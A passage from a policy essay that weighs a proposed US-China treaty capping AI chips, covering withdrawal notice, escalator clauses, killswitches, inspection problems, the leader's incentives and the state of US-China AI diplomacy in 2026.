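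A government could abuse this arrangement by doing nothing. If the United States and China cannot agree within 30 days, the old limit returns, so whichever of them wants a looser limit only has to withhold its consent. It could also demand an unrelated concession in exchange for its consent.

A treaty could reverse the default and lower the cap by two-thirds every year unless both governments agreed to stop. But that schedule could be wrong. If methods improved only 2.1-fold a year, the lowest estimate above, the cap would be about six times stricter than necessary after five years. If the cap applied to a national stock, owners would also have to give up most of their working chips each year. Scher and colleagues avoid this by letting owners keep their chips and restricting what they do with them.

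### Caps in performance units

A cap in H100-equivalents would stop owners from getting round it by replacing old chips with faster ones. Scher and colleagues define the unit as 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. They multiply the number of operations by the length of the numbers, so a chip gains nothing by doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long:

990 × 16 = 1,980 × 8 = 15,840

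This score measures only the speed of a chip's arithmetic, so the H200's extra memory does not count. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that memory matters for training, but they think speed matters more. A cap would give chipmakers a strong reason to design chips that score low but perform well. A manufacturer might also sell chips with some capacity switched off and enable it later, so inspectors would have to test what a chip could do instead of trusting its label.

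### An escalator clause for outsiders' chips

A chip treaty could copy the naval treaty of 1930 and let its members add chips once non-parties' stocks passed a set level. If the cap were meant to preserve a balance of power, this would give a worried government an alternative to leaving the treaty.

Such a clause would be easier to abuse than the naval one, because the likely members control most of the chip supply. A government that wanted a higher limit could approve exports to a friendly country outside the treaty and then cite that country's growing stock as the reason to raise it. Suppose the United States and China were the only members and the trigger was a stock of 10 million H100-equivalents outside the treaty. Other countries have about 7 million, and if their stock grew 2.5-fold a year, they would pass the trigger in about five months. The treaty could discourage this abuse by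 counting exported chips against the exporter's limit.

Members could also argue over the numbers. The high end of Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China is more than five times the low end, and a government looking for a reason to expand would cite the high end.

If the cap were meant to prevent a dangerous system, an escalator clause would be the wrong remedy, because an outsider with the 63,000 chips in the earlier example would be no less dangerous if the United States added a million. The trigger should instead lead to consultations and tighter export controls. Scher and colleagues' proposal has no escalator clause. It relies on denying chips to outsiders and, as a last resort, on sabotage or military action.

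### Long notice before withdrawal

Both drafts would last indefinitely and allow withdrawal under a supreme-interests clause. They require 12 months' notice, twice what the ABM Treaty required and four times what New START did. During that year, the departing state would have to send its advanced chipmaking equipment and every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents to council-approved custody abroad, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in earlier treaties.

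The notice would do little unless the departing state also had to surrender its chips. About 32,000 H100s could perform 10²⁷ operations in 12 months, so a state that evaded inspectors could finish a large system before its membership ended. Scher and colleagues note that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. Forcing the United States or China to hand over its chips would be far harder than coercing North Korea.

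Such strict terms might also stop governments from joining. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100, America's stock of about 29 million H100-equivalents would be worth roughly $900 billion. Newer chips cost less for the same capacity, but no president would lightly sign a treaty that made the country give up its AI industry if it left. A member willing to ignore the surrender rule could also threaten to give notice of withdrawal to extract concessions.

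### Joint custody

Scher and colleagues suggest several stronger barriers to withdrawal, which they leave out of the draft itself:

- The United States and China could install killswitches that let each permanently shut off the other's clusters.
- New chips could need regular approval from several governments to keep working.
- Members could keep important data centres in third countries, which could confiscate them if the owner left.

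Any of these would slow a cheat more than a promise would. But they would also give a rival control over computers that businesses and armed forces use every day. Beijing could threaten to shut off American chips during a crisis over Taiwan, and a hacker who took over the kill switches could shut chips off without either government's consent. The United States would have about seven times as much computing capacity at risk as China. A government could abuse a licensing system more quietly, by delaying approvals. A country that hosted other states' data centres would gain leverage over all of them.

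### How chips differ from warheads

A limit on warheads costs the economy nothing because warheads have no civilian use, but AI chips earn money, so companies would always lobby against a cap on them. Civilian use also makes inspection more sensitive. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer of Canada's Western University, notes in *Proving the Negative* (2026), an essay on the lessons of arms control, that the same cluster may run commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who checks it for forbidden training could learn about all of them.

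Owners can also switch chips to a forbidden use quickly. At the speed assumed earlier, a data centre with 100,000 H100s would pass Scher and colleagues' limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. New START's 18 inspections a year were useful because adding many warheads to missiles takes much longer, but chips would need continuous monitoring.

Chips lose their commercial value within years, while an intercontinental missile can serve for four decades. If computing per dollar grows by 30 per cent a year, a buyer can replace the capacity of a five-year-old chip for about 27 per cent of its original price. Chips held abroad as a guarantee would therefore weaken as a guarantee each year unless their owners kept adding new ones. But better training methods let old chips train more capable systems, so a treaty could not discount them as quickly as their owners do.

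### Would the leader want a cap?

American and Russian leaders could accept equal warhead limits because each country could destroy the other with or without a few hundred more warheads. Daley observes that some nuclear agreements rest partly on accepting parity and mutual vulnerability. If the winner of an AI race might gain a lasting monopoly, whoever is ahead has no comparable reason to hold back.

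A simple calculation shows what the leader's choice depends on. Suppose that a government values winning the race at 1, losing it at −1, a catastrophe that harms everyone at −10, and a cap at 0. It has an 80 per cent chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and c is the probability of a catastrophe. Racing is then worth:

0.8(1 − c) − 0.2(1 − c) − 10c = 0.6 − 10.6c

The leader prefers a cap only if it thinks the risk of catastrophe is above about 6 per cent. If its chance of winning falls to 60 per cent, a risk of 2 per cent is enough. Its rival, which expects to lose, prefers the cap at any level of risk. The values are invented, but they show why a narrow lead makes a cap easier to agree, and why agreement depends so much on how dangerous leaders think AI is. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, including the people of the country that built it.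 That would be a kind of mutual vulnerability, but they acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

American officials have talked more as if their country is ahead and expects to win. In May 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said it was "of utmost importance" to stay ahead of China in AI. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reports that he also said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails only because America was in the lead.

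### Declaring large training runs instead

Daley examines a less demanding agreement, in which the United States and China would declare in advance any training run above a certain size and let monitors observe it. Daley calls this kind of warning "a weaker bargain than a capability cap", and it should be easier to accept because both countries could still train systems as large as they liked. Each country would also be less likely to be surprised by the other.

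A duty to declare would also withstand pressure from outsiders better than a cap. If a third country bought millions of chips, the parties could build more of their own without breaking or renegotiating the agreement. Better training methods would still be a problem, because dangerous runs would eventually fall below the size that governments had to declare. Daley also warns that models can gain new abilities from extra compute when they are used, with no new training run to report.

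The proposal still depends on the leader's incentives. Daley considers it plausible only if both governments expect development to continue and neither thinks a small lead would last. If a lead could be decisive, the leader would gain nothing by warning its rival.

Two governments could not run the system alone either. Daley treats the agreement as bilateral to keep the analysis simple, but says a real one would need help from other states that host chips, cloud services or distributed training. Otherwise an American or Chinese developer could train a model abroad, and its government could deny knowing about it. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, would be especially important and diplomatically awkward. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts international nuclear inspections without being a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

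Daley worries most that verification could undermine itself. Monitoring data may reveal how a laboratory works or how fast a country can mobilise its chips, so governments will try to share less. That leaves more doubt about compliance, and opponents of the agreement can then demand more intrusive checks. Something similar happened in 1963, when Moscow offered three inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban and Washington wanted seven. They had other disagreements too, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Daley recommends using monitoring tools that reveal only whether a party has complied, and testing them jointly before negotiating positions harden. No one yet knows whether such tools could work against a determined state.

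### Would China cheat?

The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, published a much more hostile view in July 2026. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American courts would make American companies comply, and because it is behind and would gain from slowing everyone else down.

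The second reason is plausible and fits the calculation above, but the evidence for the first is thin. Dodge and Hochberg cite China's conduct under trade agreements, Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations during the Cold War, but no Chinese breach of an arms control treaty. They have a point about unequal enforcement. Russia developed a banned missile for years while the United States kept to the INF Treaty, and China has never let inspectors check its nuclear forces. A cap that relied on the Chinese government to police Chinese companies would deserve little trust.

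Dodge and Hochberg also say that neither computing power nor the other inputs to AI can be inspected or capped. According to their footnote, the AI model Claude largely wrote the section that makes this claim. The claim is hard to reconcile with their alternative, which is for the United States and its allies to deny China chips, including "the chips already in the wild". Those governments would have to track much of the hardware that a treaty would count, and do so without China's help. Dodge and Hochberg admit that enforcement of the current controls is leaky.

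### Where diplomacy stands

American and Chinese officials are talking about AI, but not about limiting chips. They held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At a summit in Washington that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit. Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

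In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. A week later, their public statements still did not explain who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump sounded more favourable to guardrails after meeting Xi in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters reported him as saying they had agreed that guardrails were good. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) says that they also discussed superintelligence without going into a definition. The only specific commitment was that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described it the next day, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,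 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Meanwhile, BigGo Finance reports, the United States unilaterally tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Washington can change those rules whenever it likes, and they do not limit American stocks of chips.

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages leading to their agreement. The second includes secure communication channels and advance notice of large training runs. Neither government has promised such notice. The third would include negotiations on limiting training and moving chips into monitored facilities.
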